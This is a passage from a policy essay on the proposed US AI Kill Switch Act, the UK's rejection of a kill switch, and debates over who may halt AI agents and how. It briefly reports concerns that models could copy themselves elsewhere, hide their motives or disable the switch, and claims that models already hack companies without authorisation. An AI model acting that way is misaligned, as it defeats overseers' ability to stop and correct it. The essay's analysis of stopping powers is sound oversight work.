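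The British government rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes a warning that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States. The warning is a fair objection to relying on a British switch alone, because closing a data centre in Britain does not stop a model that runs in Virginia. It is a weaker argument against having the power at all, since a dangerous system may run in Britain too.

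The refusal may not cover every measure. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a week earlier the government had declined to support a separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

### Arguments over a public stopping power

Lieu wants Congress to pass the American bill this year because, according to his office, advanced models are already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a commonsense safeguard for human control (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Perez's findings partly support the bill's backers. Where an agent had no stop, it was usually because the technology was missing, and a company may not pay to build it unless a law or a customer requires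 it.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would use them, because it names the official who gives the order and the company that carries it out.

The bill only partly specifies what would be shut off. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them. The bill's orders go to the model's developer, so a customer's program could keep running and switch to another company's model.

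Klaassen and Frazier's concern is most convincing about when a halt is justified. The bill counts any pursuit of an unintended goal outside testing as a loss of control, even if it does no harm. An agent that tidied a customer's files in a way nobody had asked for might qualify. The requirement that orders be proportionate should prevent a national shutdown over something so minor, but it leaves much to one official's judgment.

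Paul objected in the Senate that an open-ended mandate could reach ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. The House bill's size thresholds address much of this objection, since a small medical software firm would fall below them. But the firm's product could still fail if it ran on a large model that the government halted. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider requiring a move to a backup or an earlier version, which would help only if one existed and somebody had tested it.

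Other critics doubt that a kill switch can work. The Indian Express reports that most experts consider it impractical, though it cites no survey. Its reasons include that models run in many data centres with backup systems, and that hackers could take over the switch. The June withdrawal is good evidence against the first reason, because Anthropic cut off two models worldwide without visiting any data centres. A developer can do that only while it controls every copy. It cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, and Lieu has acknowledged that his bill as written does not cover such open-weight models.

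Checking who sent each stop command reduces the risk from hackers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the concern that clever models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. Keeping the control out of the agent's reach helps with this. The public record contains few cases of AI systems resisting a stop, but most of the systems in it were not agents, so it is weak evidence about more capable systems.

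Some engineers propose putting the stop control in the processors, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their permission to run. The system would then halt if nobody acted. However, changing chip designs could take years, and a late renewal would wrongly stop every system using those chips.

A halt involving several companies also needs a coordinator. When a computer worm called Conficker spread from late 2008, security firms and internet registries contained it through a voluntary group. One member later explained that the group couldn't force members to do anything, because they would quit. Perez therefore wants a plan in place before an agent goes into use, binding every company whose help would be needed to stop it. He would also let an agency order model hosts and computing providers to interrupt an agent in an emergency.

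Such a power could itself cause large-scale harm, because a needless order against a widely used model could stop hospitals, banks and network defenders at the same time. A needless halt at the loan desk, by comparison, delays the bank by 50 minutes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

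The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Perez would require each order to state its reasons, name the activity to be stopped and lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. As with the bank's 15-minute pause, a lapse would be risky if the danger remained and an official missed the deadline. But automatic expiry is easier to defend here, because an agency with legal staff can renew an order on time and the company can keep its model switched off voluntarily.
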